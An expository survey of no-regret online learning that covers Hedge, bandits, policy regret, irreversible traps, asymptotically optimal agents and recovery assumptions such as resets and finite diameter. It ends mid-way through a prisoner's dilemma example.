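# When no-regret learning from advisors fails because some mistakes cannot be undone

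## Learning from advisors and what a no-regret guarantee promises

No-regret learning is a branch of machine learning theory. It studies algorithms, called learners, that repeatedly make the same kind of decision using recommendations from several advisors, when nobody knows at the start which advisors are good. A no-regret learner does nearly as well, on average, as the best single advisor would have done. The statistician James Hannan proved the first result of this kind in the 1950s, and computer scientists developed the algorithms now in common use from about 1990 onwards. Typical applications are investment, online advertising and routing network traffic.

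In all of these cases, a bad decision does some harm and the learner then moves on to the next one, but that isn't possible everywhere. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) points out that nearly all of learning theory assumes, openly or not, that no single mistake is too harmful. It gives surgical robots and autonomous weapons as cases where nobody would want a machine to learn by trial and error. Researchers disagree about what can replace that assumption, and their disagreement is easier to follow once the original guarantee has been stated.

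*A decision-theoretic generalization of on-line learning and an application to boosting* (Freund and Schapire, 1997) introduces the problem with a gambler who keeps losing at the races and decides to let his more successful friends bet for him. He stakes a fixed sum on every race and divides it among the friends according to how well each has been doing. He wants to end the season with nearly as much as he would have had if he had given all the money to the friend who won the most.

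In the general version there are N advisors (the technical literature calls them experts) and T rounds. In each round, the learner picks an advisor and follows its recommendation. Every advisor then receives a loss between 0 (nothing went wrong) and 1 (the worst possible outcome). The learner incurs the loss of the advisor it followed and also sees the losses of all the others. Regret is the learner's total loss minus the total loss of the single advisor that did best in hindsight. If the learner's total loss after 10,000 rounds is 3,100 and the best advisor's is 3,000, the regret is 100.

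A learner is "no-regret" if its total regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so that its regret per round goes to zero. The name is slightly misleading, because total regret may still grow forever. The standard is also purely relative to the best advisor. If that advisor loses 0.6 a round, a no-regret learner will end up losing about 0.6 a round too.

The theory is remarkable for how little it assumes about where the losses come from. In *How to Use Expert Advice*, Cesa-Bianchi, Freund and colleagues (1997) make no assumptions about how the sequence of events arises. The events may come from the weather, or from an opponent who picks each loss to do the learner as much harm as possible.

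### How Hedge weights its advisors

Suppose the advice is always yes or no, and one unknown advisor is never wrong. *Prediction, Learning, and Games* (Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi, 2006) describes a simple strategy in which the learner follows the majority and, after each round, discards every advisor that was wrong. Each time the learner makes a mistake, at least half of the remaining advisors were also wrong and are discarded, so with ten advisors it makes at most three mistakes.

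Without an infallible advisor this is too harsh, since the best of the ten may well be wrong on the first day. The algorithm called Hedge, or exponential weights, shrinks the weight of an advisor where the majority strategy would discard it. Every advisor starts with a weight of 1. In each round the learner picks an advisor at random, with probability equal to that advisor's share of the total weight, and after seeing the losses it updates every weight by the rule

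new weight = old weight × e^(−η × loss)

where η (eta) is a small positive number, the learning rate. A loss of 0 leaves the weight alone. A loss of 1 multiplies it by e^(−η), which for η = 0.043 is about 0.96.

The reductions of four per cent multiply over the rounds. An advisor's weight is e^(−η × its total loss so far), so if one advisor steadily loses more than another, the ratio between their weights grows exponentially. Suppose one advisor loses 0.4 a round on average and another loses 0.5. After 1,000 rounds their totals differ by 100, and with η = 0.043 the worse advisor has about a seventieth of the better one's weight. After 2,000 rounds it has less than a five-thousandth. Its weight never reaches zero, so an advisor that starts badly and then improves can regain a larger share of the total weight.

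Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi prove that with the right learning rate the expected regret of this procedure is at most

√(T ln N / 2)

where ln is the natural logarithm. For 10 advisors and 10,000 rounds that comes to about 107 in total, or about 0.01 a round. Over a million rounds the total rises to about 1,070, while the average falls to 0.001. Extra advisors cost very little: with 1,000 of them in place of 10, the bound for 10,000 rounds goes from 107 to 186.

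The proof is short, and it shows where the two ingredients of the bound come from. It follows the sum of all the weights, which starts at N. At the end the sum is at least as large as the weight of the best advisor alone, e^(−η × best total loss). In the other direction, each round multiplies the sum by at most e^(−η × learner's expected loss + η²/8), because the learner loses heavily only when advisors with a lot of weight lose heavily, and then the sum shrinks a lot. Putting the two facts together and taking logarithms gives

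learner's expected loss ≤ best advisor's loss + (ln N)/η + ηT/8

The term (ln N)/η accounts for learning slowly, and it grows as η shrinks. The term ηT/8 accounts for reacting too strongly to the latest losses, and it grows with η. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, at η = √(8 ln N / T). In the example, η is then about 0.043 and each term is about 54.

This choice of η requires knowing T in advance. If T is unknown, the learner can decrease η each round, which roughly doubles the bound, to about 215 in the example.

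The learner also needs to choose at random, because an opponent who knows a deterministic rule can make the learner wrong in every round. Suppose one advisor always predicts 0 and the other always predicts 1. One of them will have been right at least half the time, so after T rounds the learner's regret is at least T/2, and the average regret never falls below 1/2. Randomising removes this weakness, but the guarantee then applies to expected loss. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi show that bad luck in the draws adds only modestly to the regret. In the example, the learner's actual regret stays below about 260 with probability 99 per cent.

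No learner can do much better than Hedge when nothing is known about the losses. *Machine Learning The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (Seldin, 2025) explains why. If a fair coin decides every loss of every advisor, any learner's expected loss is T/2. But for large N and T, the luckiest of the N advisors beats T/2 by about √(T ln N / 2), which is the Hedge bound.

### When the learner sees only what it tried

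So far the learner has seen every advisor's loss, whichever one it followed. An investor gets this kind of feedback because he can look up the prices of stocks he did not buy. But a doctor sees only how the patient responds to the treatment she gave, and never learns how the same patient would have done on another. Problems with this more limited feedback are called bandit problems, after the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit", because a player choosing among several arms sees only the payout of the arm she pulls.

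Hedge cannot run unchanged on such a problem because most of the losses it needs are missing. An algorithm called EXP3 estimates them. It divides the loss it observes by the probability with which it chose that action, and it enters zero for all the others. If the learner picks an action with probability one tenth and sees a loss of 0.5, it records a loss of 5. Since that happens only one time in ten, the estimates are right on average, but they vary widely. Seldin shows that with this noise the regret bound for K actions becomes √(2KT ln K). For 10 actions and 10,000 rounds that is about 680, which is √K times the bound of 215 that the same style of proof gives for Hedge.

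The learner gets no information about an action it does not take, so it must take every action, including the bad ones, often enough to tell them apart. This is called exploration, and the learner must balance it against exploitation, which means taking the action that looks best so far. UCB1, a widely used bandit algorithm for losses drawn from fixed probability distributions, first plays every action once. After that it always picks the action with the highest plausible value given the evidence, which favours actions it has rarely tried. The algorithm in *Universal Learning of Repeated Matrix Games* (Poland and Hutter, 2005) forces exploration by ignoring the advisors' records and picking an advisor at random, with a small probability that declines over time.

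Seldin analyses how long a learner should explore when it has two actions whose average results differ by a known gap. The learner tries both equally often for a while, then stays with the one that did better. With a gap of 0.1 and 10,000 rounds, the best trial phase in his analysis lasts about 1,840 rounds. By design, the learner takes the worse action about 920 times in that phase and loses about 92 as a result. Smaller gaps need longer trials, because the number of rounds needed to tell two actions apart grows with one over the square of the gap.

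One of Seldin's exercises isolates the cause of this extra regret. The learner still observes only one action a round, but it can observe a different action from the one it takes. When the outcomes come from fixed probabilities, regret then stops growing with time. These bandits are therefore hard because the learner can find out about an action only by taking it, so exploring adds to its regret.

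### When actions change the situation

Both settings treat the rounds as separate. Seldin contrasts a doctor who sees a series of different patients, where treating one has no effect on the condition of the next, with a doctor who treats the same patient repeatedly, where today's treatment changes the patient's state tomorrow. The usual model for the second case is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each action in each state, and the probabilities of moving from one state to another, which depend only on the current state and action. A solution is a policy, a rule that assigns an action to each state. Finding a good policy takes planning even when every immediate outcome is known, because an action with a poor reward today may lead to a much better state, and vice versa.

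Poland and Hutter call environments of this sort reactive. They note that most learning theory has dealt with passive problems, in which actions affect the present loss but not the future, and that useful performance bounds are often impossible to get in reactive ones. Feedback about other advisors also becomes harder to rely on. If the learner has followed one advisor for a week, it may still be able to find out how a second advisor has done on its own, but that is no evidence of how the second would do from the learner's current situation.

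### What the guarantee takes for granted

The Hedge bound is a theorem that holds even against the most hostile opponent, but it depends on several assumptions that are easy to miss.

Losses lie between 0 and 1. Poland and Hutter call this "an important restriction" and say it applies to all standard algorithms of this kind. It is harmless if the largest possible loss, M, is known. The learner then divides all losses by M, runs Hedge, and multiplies the bound by M. With M = 1,000, the regret in the running example can then reach 107,000, or more than 10 a round. This is still formally a no-regret guarantee because the average regret eventually goes to zero, but that takes a long time. No algorithm can remove the dependence on M. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi show that when any prediction can incur the maximum loss while another would have lost nothing, a suitable sequence makes any learner lose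 at least M × log N, even though one of the advisors loses nothing.

Regret compares the learner's losses with an advisor's on the same sequence of situations, the one that actually occurred. In Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi's formulation, the regret of a round is the change in loss if the learner had chosen differently and the environment "did not change its action". This is the right comparison for a small investor, whose purchases do not move the market. The theorem also covers opponents who respond to the learner, but the advisor is still judged on the situations that the learner's own past choices produced. *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) describes the advisor's loss in this comparison as the loss in a peculiar case where the opponent reacts to the learner's original moves while the learner secretly plays others. The paper proposes a different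 measure, policy regret, which lets the situations change along with the choices.

Finally, a no-regret guarantee concerns only the average regret per round. Plaut and colleagues note that the learner may make arbitrarily many mistakes, and arbitrarily severe ones, provided that this average goes to zero. The bound does not restrict how the regret is spread over the rounds. A learner that does about a hundredth worse than the best advisor in each of 10,000 rounds stays within the bound of 107. So does a learner that matches the best advisor in all but 107 rounds and suffers the maximum possible loss in those.

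## How one permanent mistake breaks the guarantee

A learner that suffers the maximum loss in 107 of 10,000 rounds has done little harm if the maximum is 1 and its actions don't affect later rounds. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) attribute the absence of catastrophe in the standard model to these two conditions: losses have a fixed limit, and the learner and the best policy face the same sequence of situations. Without the limit, one loss can be as large as all the others combined. If actions can change the situation, an action with a small immediate loss can make every later round worse.

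The effect of a huge single loss is visible in the Hedge bound, which grows in proportion to the largest possible loss. If one error can cause a loss of 10,000, as much as 10,000 ordinary rounds at their worst, the bound allows 107 such errors. If the largest possible loss grows in proportion to the number of rounds, T, the bound grows as T√T, and average regret need not go to zero.

A mistake that permanently raises later losses is harder to notice, because every loss stays between 0 and 1 and the theorem still applies. Poland and Hutter give an example with two advisors, one who always recommends action 0 and one who always recommends action 1. Nobody loses anything as long as the learner repeats its first action. Once it switches, both advisors lose 1 in every later round, whatever the learner does.

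Hedge does very badly here because the two advisors always have equal losses, so their weights stay equal and the learner keeps choosing between them with equal probability. On average it first switches in round 3, and it loses about 9,997 over 10,000 rounds. It would have lost nothing by following either advisor from the start. Yet its regret is zero, within the Hedge bound of 59 for two advisors, because in each round the other advisor loses just as much. Poland and Hutter accept that after the switch "we perform badly, but so do all experts", and they compare the learner with what an advisor could achieve in the learner's own situation.

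### A first action that fixes every later loss

One could hope that a cleverer learner would avoid such harm. Arora and colleagues proved that none can avoid it in general. In their model the loss in round t may depend on everything the learner has done so far, so they write it as f_t(x₁, …, x_t), where x₁ is the first action and x_t the current one. Standard regret compares the learner's total loss with the total of

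f_t(x₁, …, x_{t−1}, y)

for the best fixed action y, with the learner's past left as it was. Policy regret compares the learner's total loss with the total of

f_t(y, …, y, y)

which is what the learner would have lost had it played y from the first round on. When the past has no influence on losses, the two measures are the same.

Their Theorem 1 shows that for every learner, some opponent can make the learner's policy regret grow in proportion to T. The proof takes a few lines.

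1. Take any action the learner might choose in round 1, and call it the bad action. Let p be the probability that the learner chooses it.
2. The opponent sets all losses in round 1 to zero.
3. From round 2 onwards, every action costs 1 if the learner's first action was the bad one, and every action costs 0 if it was not.
4. The learner's expected loss is therefore p(T − 1), or roughly pT.
5. A learner that had played any other action from the start would have lost nothing, so the policy regret is also at least p(T − 1).

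The opponent's best choice is the learner's most likely first action, which has probability at least 1/K when there are K actions. With ten actions, the policy regret is therefore at least about 1,000 over 10,000 rounds and 100,000 over a million, so the average never falls much below 0.1 a round.

Randomising, which protects the learner in the ordinary setting, does not help here. The opponent only has to know p, and a single unlucky draw determines the outcome of every later round. Better feedback does not help either, because the learner makes the only choice that matters before it observes anything.

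Harm can also build up without any permanent mistake. Arora and colleagues describe an opponent that copies the calculations of the bandit algorithm EXP3 and sets each action's loss equal to the probability EXP3 currently gives it. EXP3's probabilities gradually become almost equal, so with ten actions it keeps losing about 0.1 a round. If a learner always played the same action against this opponent, its average loss would go to zero, whichever action it chose.

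### Why standard regret does not register the damage

The standard regret in the proof above is exactly zero. Every action has zero loss in round 1, and all actions have the same loss from round 2 onwards, so changing only the current action makes no difference. The learner may incur the maximum loss in every later round, but so does every alternative, because each is evaluated after the learner's disastrous first move.

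A learner can therefore achieve low regret either by choosing well or by making the alternatives worse. Arora and colleagues imagine an algorithm that finds an action that always leads the opponent to give every action a loss of 1 in the next round, and then repeats it forever. Its regret stops growing, which is the best possible result by that measure, but it has only learned "how to make its competitors look bad".

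Standard regret and policy regret can rank strategies in opposite order. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) gives an example. If the learner's previous two actions were the same, repeating that action pays 1/2 and switching pays 1. If they were different, every action pays 0. A learner that always plays the same action earns 1/2 a round. No other fixed action would have earned more, so its policy regret is zero. But its standard regret over T rounds is about T/2, because switching in any single round would have paid 1. A learner that alternates between two actions earns nothing after the opening rounds. Its standard regret is close to zero, because no other action would have paid in any of those later rounds, but its policy regret is about T/2.

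This game is artificial, and the same paper gives a reason to expect less conflict in practice. If both players in a repeated game use no-regret algorithms that are stable, meaning that changing a few past moves hardly changes what the algorithm does later, then both also have low policy regret. Hedge and EXP3 are both stable. This result is reassuring for a trader who faces other traders using similar methods. But it assumes that a few moves have little lasting effect on the opponent, so it does not cover traps, where a single move can have a permanent effect.

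Researchers now accept Theorem 1 and try to work around it. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) adopts policy regret as "the natural benchmark" for opponents who adapt. Some authors limit how far back the opponent remembers. *Learning Safely Without Knowing the World* (2026) allows unlimited memory but requires the opponent's total reaction to the learner's history to grow no faster than √T. The opponent in the proof of Theorem 1 exceeds that limit because one action shifts the loss by 1 in every later round, for a total of about T.

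### Two worlds that mirror each other

Theorem 1 involves an opponent who knows the learner's algorithm and designs the losses to hurt it, but the same result holds without an opponent. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) shows this with two simple worlds that follow fixed rules.

A learner is in one of two worlds and does not know which. In one world, it earns 1 every time it takes action a, but if it ever takes action b, it moves to a second state where it earns 0 forever, whatever it does. This state is a trap, which Kosoy defines as a state that, once reached, forces regret to grow in proportion to time. In the other world, b earns 1 every time and a leads to the trap.

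Suppose the learner tries b first with probability p. It loses about pT on average in the world where b is the trap, and about (1 − p)T in the world where a is the trap. These expected losses add up to about T, so any algorithm loses about T/2 or more on average in at least one of the worlds. The best worst-case strategy is to toss a coin, which loses about T/2 on average in either world.

The learner in this example may know both sets of rules in full and lack only one yes-or-no fact. A single action reveals that fact, and the learner then knows everything about its world. In an ordinary bandit problem, the loss from finding this out would be small. In Seldin's example, the learner lost about 92 over 10,000 rounds by having to tell two actions apart. Here it can lose all 10,000, and if it discovers the fact by making the permanent mistake, it can no longer use what it has learned.

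A well-founded guess reduces the expected loss, but the loss still grows in proportion to the number of rounds. If the learner is rightly 99 per cent confident that a is safe, it takes a, and its expected loss averages 0.01 per round. Over 10,000 rounds the expected loss is 100, close to the Hedge bound for ten advisors. Over a million rounds it is 10,000, while the Hedge bound is only 1,070. Kosoy concludes that nobody can overcome the problem without prior knowledge of the environment, and her own algorithm gets some of that knowledge from a mentor.

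The problem has been known at least since *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, in which Marcus Hutter described an almost identical pair of environments. The system's first output sends it "to heaven", with full credit in every later round, or "to hell", with none. Hutter also concluded that no single system can perform well in both environments. Plaut and colleagues call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem and describe the dilemma in general terms. Any action the learner has not tried could lead to paradise or disaster, so it can neither neglect the action nor risk taking it.

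*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) tests learners that choose between two arms, one of which may carry a risk of severe loss. Ordinary Bayesian learners, which weigh the possibilities by probability, did poorly when their initial beliefs were badly wrong. They took the world to be mostly safe and kept pulling the dangerous arm because it usually paid well. A more cautious "infra-Bayesian" learner does not assign a single probability to the risk and prepares for the worst case. In a fairly safe world, this caution gave it substantially higher regret than the ordinary learners. Pulling an arm in this experiment does not affect later payoffs, so the losses are large but not permanent, though the learners face the same dilemma between too much risk and too much caution.

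Many published guarantees avoid the problem of the mirrored worlds by redefining regret. One common version divides time into episodes and compares the learner in each episode with the best policy for that episode alone, taking the learner's earlier actions as given. A learner that enters a trap in the first episode then has no regret in any later episode. Plaut and colleagues call this "defining regret relative to prior errors" and observe that a learner in Hell counts as successful, since all its actions are now equally good.

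Kosoy adds that algorithms designed for such measures and meant to work in a wide enough range of environments eventually enter every trap they encounter, because they explore at random. Even infrequent exploration is enough. Suppose a learner in the world where a is safe explores in round t with probability 1/t, and picks a or b with equal probability when it explores. After 10,000 rounds, the chance that it has never picked b is about 0.6 per cent.

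### Learners that become optimal in the limit

If no learner can match the best policy from the start, we could require only that it eventually does as well as possible from wherever it has ended up. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) defines two versions of this requirement. The value of a policy at a given moment is its expected total future reward, with distant rewards counting for less, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A learner is strongly asymptotically optimal if the gap between its value and the best possible value goes to zero. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of that gap over time goes to zero. A weakly optimal learner may therefore keep making serious errors forever, provided they become rare enough.

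In a bandit problem where one arm pays out two times in three and the other one time in three, strong optimality means that the probability of choosing the better arm approaches 1. Weak optimality requires only that the share of rounds in which the learner chooses that arm approaches 1. Both are hard to achieve because the learner must succeed in every environment of a given class. Here the class contains all computable environments, roughly every world that a computer program could simulate, including worlds with randomness.

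Both versions are as lenient about traps as standard regret is. Lattimore and Hutter remark that a learner that enters an inescapable hell is optimal by their definition, because no policy could do better from there. They say this seems unavoidable when learning in environments that contain traps.

Lattimore and Hutter proved that no deterministic policy can meet the strong version, at least for any computable way of discounting the future. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, then showed that a randomising learner can, provided it does not become ever more far-sighted. Their learner, Inq, explores more often when it expects to learn more. Its probability of exploring falls towards zero, but it never stops exploring for good.

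A year later, the same three researchers showed what such a learner should expect in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020). They assume that the true environment contains no heaven (the "No Heaven" assumption), which means that the learner's value never approaches 1, so it cannot secure nearly the maximum reward for the rest of time. It may still receive the maximum reward in infinitely many rounds, as long as enough worse rounds come in between.

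Their first theorem is that if a learner is strongly asymptotically optimal and there is no heaven, then for any event, with probability 1, the event either happens or becomes inaccessible. An event is accessible while the learner keeps getting recognisable opportunities to cause it. More exactly, some recognisable kind of situation must recur infinitely often, and following some fixed plan from there for a fixed number of steps must have at least a fixed chance ε of causing the event.

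The proof depends on a lemma called "Try Everything". Suppose the learner has carried out some plan nine times and never does so again, although the situation that calls for it keeps coming back. Consider a second world that is identical to the real one until the plan is carried out a tenth time, and then gives the maximum reward forever. The learner never makes the tenth attempt, so it has the same experiences and behaves the same way in both worlds. In the second world, it keeps passing up a chance at the maximum reward forever, and by the No Heaven assumption its own value stays well short of that. It is therefore not asymptotically optimal there. But the second world is computable, so it belongs to the class in which the learner must succeed. This is a contradiction, so the learner must carry out the plan infinitely often.

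If every attempt has at least a one per cent chance of causing the event, the chance that the event has not happened is at most 0.7 per cent after 500 separate attempts and below one in 20,000 after 1,000. With infinitely many attempts that chance is zero, which proves the theorem.

Suppose the event is the learner's own destruction. A learner that tries everything will eventually either destroy itself or lose the ability to do so, which Cohen and colleagues call incapacitation. The word does not always fit, since a chess program cannot destroy itself by playing chess, yet we wouldn't normally call it incapacitated. But for a capable system acting in the real world, Cohen and colleagues argue, losing the ability to destroy itself would be a drastic loss of power. They compare it to a mental hospital where patients may not have pens.

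For weakly asymptotically optimal learners, the conclusion is slightly milder. The event either happens or stops being *regularly* accessible. In the second case, opportunities for it may continue, but not in any fixed share of rounds.

Cohen and colleagues consider this more significant than the familiar fact that no-regret learners fall into traps, because asymptotic optimality is a weaker requirement and still dooms the learner. A no-regret learner has to do nearly as well as was possible from the beginning, while an asymptotically optimal one has to do only as well as is still possible. One co-author recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never jumped to find out, as an asymptotically optimal learner would have had to, but it bothered him that he might be missing something wonderful every day.

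### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem's "with probability 1" refers to an infinite future, so the destructive attempt could come after any number of uneventful years. The theorem also applies only to learners that meet a very demanding requirement, which is to become optimal in every computable environment, including contrived ones that reward only the tenth attempt at an otherwise pointless action. A learner that can rule out such environments, or that has a more modest goal, may escape the theorem's conclusion. Cohen and colleagues themselves propose a learner called Mentee, which aims only to do at least as well as a mentor.

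AIXI, an idealised learner that Hutter proposed, also has a weaker aim than succeeding in every computable environment. It gives each of these environments a prior probability and takes the actions with the highest expected reward. It is not asymptotically optimal, and it may stop exploring when the likely benefit no longer outweighs the reward it would give up.

Cohen and colleagues work through a simplified case. Action 0 always gives a reward of 1/2. Action 1 gives 0 before some unknown round and 1 in every round after that, but there is an even chance that the rewards never start. At the start, trying action 1 once has an expected value of 0.5875, against 0.5 for never trying it, so the learner should explore. If it tries action 1 in round 100 and gets nothing, the probability that the rewards never start rises to 102/103. Another attempt is then worth at most about 0.455, so the learner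 never tries action 1 again. This may be the wrong choice, but it avoids experimenting forever. Cohen and colleagues call it reasonable in light of their theorem.

Giving up exploration is also dangerous, because the learner then relies on its initial beliefs. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows how to construct a "dogmatic prior" for any computable policy, however poor. This prior gives a high probability to a world that behaves normally while the learner follows the policy, but sends it to hell, with zero reward forever, if it ever deviates. A learner that follows the policy never gets evidence against this belief, because it observes the same things whether or not deviating would lead to hell.

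Their proof shows that even a policy with a low expected value can keep the learner from deviating. Suppose the prior makes the learner follow the policy whenever it expects a value above 0.1 from doing so. The learner then believes in the threat with probability 1/1.1, or about 91 per cent, and expects at most about 0.09 from any deviation. If it expects 0.11 from its present policy, it will therefore stay with it, even if another action would have brought it 0.9. It never falls into a trap, but it may follow a poor policy for its whole existence to avoid a trap that doesn't exist.

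## The case for assuming that errors can be made up for

Most researchers who study learning in worlds that react to the learner's actions assume that there are no traps, so the learner can always make up for an error by behaving well later. Plaut and colleagues call this the most common assumption in the field, though they reject it for high-stakes uses.

The assumption that errors can be made up for holds for many tasks. A chess program that loses a game can play another, and a commuter who picks a slow road can take a different one tomorrow. Even when other people react to a decision, the damage often fades. *Exploration-Exploitation Tradeoffs for Experts Algorithms in Reactive Environments*, by de Farias and Megiddo, gives the example of an airline whose prices can move the whole market. If a price turns out badly, the airline can change it. For tasks like these, a learner with no helper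 and almost no prior knowledge can have a performance guarantee, often with an explicit rate.

### Resets

The crudest way to make errors recoverable is to put the learner back at the start every H rounds, whatever it has done. Researchers call each stretch an episode. Computer games and simulated robots are easy to reset this way.

If the environment resets after each episode, a trap lasts only until the episode ends. In Kosoy's two mirrored worlds, one action earns 1 forever and the other leads to a state that earns nothing. Without resets, a learner that tosses a coin loses about 5,000 on average over 10,000 rounds. With a reset every ten rounds, it loses at most 10, because it can choose the right action in every later episode. Judging each episode separately is fair here because no harm carries over.

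*Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (Azar, Osband and Munos, 2017) analyses this setting for a Markov decision process with S states and A actions. Once T is large enough, the regret of its algorithm is at most √(HSAT), up to constant and logarithmic factors, which matches the known lower bound for all algorithms. The guarantee weakens as resets become rarer. If the only reset comes at the end of the task, H equals T and the bound exceeds T, the most the learner could lose.

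### Worlds without one-way doors

Many tasks have no reset button, but the learner may be able to find its own way back. Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, measure how long this takes by the diameter of a Markov decision process. For any two states, some policy gets from the first to the second fastest, and it needs a certain number of rounds on average. The diameter D is the largest of these numbers:

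D = max over s ≠ s′ of min over π of E[rounds to reach s′ from s under policy π]

For example, a robot might move through a row of ten rooms, one room per round. The diameter is 9, the number of rounds it needs to get from one end to the other. If one door sticks and opens on average once in 50 tries, the diameter rises to 58. If that door locks behind the robot for good, the diameter is infinite. Specialists call a world with a finite diameter "communicating", because every state can be reached from every other.

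The algorithm of Jaksch and colleagues, UCRL2, knows which states and actions exist but not the rewards or the transition probabilities. It works in phases:

1. From its observations so far, it estimates every reward and transition probability, with margins of error that shrink as observations accumulate.
2. Among all the worlds that fit within these margins, it picks the one that offers the highest average reward.
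3. It follows the best policy for that world until it has taken some action in some state as often in this phase as in all earlier phases together. Then it starts a new phase.

This is the optimism of UCB1 applied to whole worlds. The learner does well if its optimistic guess is right, and otherwise collects the observations that correct it. The same rule would be disastrous in a world with traps, because any untried action could lead to very high reward and so looks attractive, even if it actually leads to a trap. In a communicating world, the learner needs at most about D rounds to get back to a good part of the world after a bad guess.

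Regret here is the difference between the learner's total reward and T times the best long-run average reward. That average is the same from every starting state, so the learner gets no allowance for having wandered somewhere bad. Jaksch and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the regret of UCRL2 is at most

34 · D · S · √(A · T · log(T/δ))

They also prove that for any algorithm there is a world with diameter D in which its expected regret is at least

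0.015 · √(D · S · A · T)

The second result holds when there are at least ten states and ten actions, the diameter is not too small, and T is at least DSA. *Near-optimal Optimistic Reinforcement Learning using Empirical Bernstein Inequalities* (2019) shows that a later algorithm, UCRL-V, closes the gap between the two bounds up to logarithmic factors.

For any fixed diameter, then, average regret goes to zero, but how soon the guarantee becomes useful depends heavily on the diameter. With two states, two actions, δ = 0.05 and ten billion rounds, the UCRL2 bound is about 0.05 a round for a diameter of 10 and about 0.5 for a diameter of 100. At a diameter of about 204 it reaches 1 a round, which guarantees nothing because rewards lie between 0 and 1. With only a million rounds, the bound is already useless at a diameter of 3. These are worst-case figures, and the actual regret may be far lower.

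No algorithm can remove the dependence on the diameter D. If D grows in proportion to the number of rounds, so that DSA equals T, the lower bound on total regret becomes 0.015T, and average regret per round is at least 0.015 however long the task lasts. If D is infinite, the upper bound is infinite for every T.

The diameter can also be infinite without a trap, if the learner has no way of reaching some very good state. *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (2018) compares two worlds. In one, an action called b brings an average reward of 1 a round, but only after 1/ε rounds on average, where ε may be tiny. In the other, ε is zero, so b never leads to that reward, and the best average is 1/2, from a different action. No learner can tell a tiny ε from zero, so without prior knowledge it has to keep trying b, and its regret cannot grow only logarithmically.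 TUCRL, one of the paper's algorithms, still has regret of order √T, so unreachable good states slow learning but don't make no-regret learning impossible, as a trap can.

It is also enough for the learner to be able to get back to the best state, rather than to every state. *REGAL* (2012) replaces the diameter with a "one-way diameter", which measures only how long it takes to reach the best state from any other. Jaksch and colleagues note that this gives a smaller bound, but that the learner must know a limit on the relevant quantity in advance to benefit fully.

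### Opponents with short memories

The same idea works against an opponent who chooses the losses, provided the opponent forgets older actions. Arora and colleagues say that an opponent has memory m if the loss in each round depends only on the current action and the m actions before it. The ordinary case is m = 0. A penalty for switching actions corresponds to m = 1, since it depends only on the current action and the previous one.

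Their construction turns any ordinary bandit algorithm into one with low policy regret. It divides the T rounds into blocks of τ rounds, with τ larger than m. At the start of each block, the bandit algorithm picks an action, and the learner repeats it until the block ends. The bandit algorithm then receives only the average loss over the block, as if the block were one round.

In the first m rounds of a block, the opponent still remembers actions from the previous one. After that, it remembers only the current action, so the losses are exactly what they would have been if the learner had played this action from the beginning. Standard regret and policy regret can therefore differ by at most m per block. If R(J) is the bandit algorithm's regret over J rounds, this gives

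policy regret ≤ τ · R(T/τ) + Tm/τ + τ

The first term is the bandit algorithm's regret, scaled up because each of its rounds lasts τ real rounds. The second is the loss from the opponent's memory of earlier blocks, and the third accounts for an incomplete block at the end. Longer blocks shrink the second term but give the bandit algorithm fewer rounds to learn from.

Suppose T is 1,000,000, there are two actions, and m = 1. With EXP3 as the bandit algorithm, Arora and colleagues' formula gives a block length of about 47 rounds. The first two terms are about 21,000 each, so policy regret is at most about 43,000, or 0.043 a round. Against an opponent without memory, the same bound for EXP3 is about 3,100, or 0.003 a round. A memory of one round makes the guarantee about fourteen times weaker. The bound grows as T^(2/3) instead of √T. This is not a flaw of the construction, since Arora and colleagues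 report in their later work on repeated games that Dekel and others proved a matching lower bound for bandit problems with switching costs.

Longer memories require longer blocks. The table gives the block length that minimises the bound in the same example, for a learner that knows m.

| Opponent's memory (m) | Best block length | Bound on policy regret per round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74 | 0.04 |
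| 100 | 1,600 | 0.19 |
| 1,000 | 7,200 | 0.41 |
| 10,000 | 32,100 | 0.90 |

When the opponent's memory, m, reaches about 13,500 rounds, just over one per cent of T, the bound exceeds 1 per round and no longer guarantees anything. As m approaches T, a block longer than m fills almost the whole task, so the learner can test only one action. The opponent who sets all later losses according to the learner's first action is the extreme case, because its memory lasts until the end of the task.

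One could instead treat the opponent as a Markov decision process whose states are the possible sequences of the last m actions. With two actions and a memory of 20 rounds, this gives more than a million states, and UCRL2's bound grows in proportion to their number. The block construction avoids this problem because it compares the learner only with fixed actions, not with every policy that reacts to the past. Even so, in a later paper Arora and colleagues call a strict memory limit "somewhat stringent", since real opponents may remember everything but give old events less weight.

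### Giving each advisor time

Blocks also matter when the learner chooses among advisors with strategies of their own. The standard example is the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each cooperate or defect in each round. Suppose each player loses 0.2 if both cooperate and 0.8 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector loses nothing and the other loses 1. The opponent plays tit for tat, cooperating at first and then copying the learner's previous move.

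In any single round, defecting loses 0.2 less than cooperating, whatever the opponent does, so an ordinary no-regret learner learns to defect. It then loses 0.8 a round, whereas steady cooperation would have lost 0.2. Comparing losses over two rounds is enough to show that cooperating is better. If the opponent is about to cooperate, defecting twice loses 0.8 in total and cooperating twice loses 0.4. If the opponent is about to defect, the totals are 1.6 and 1.2.

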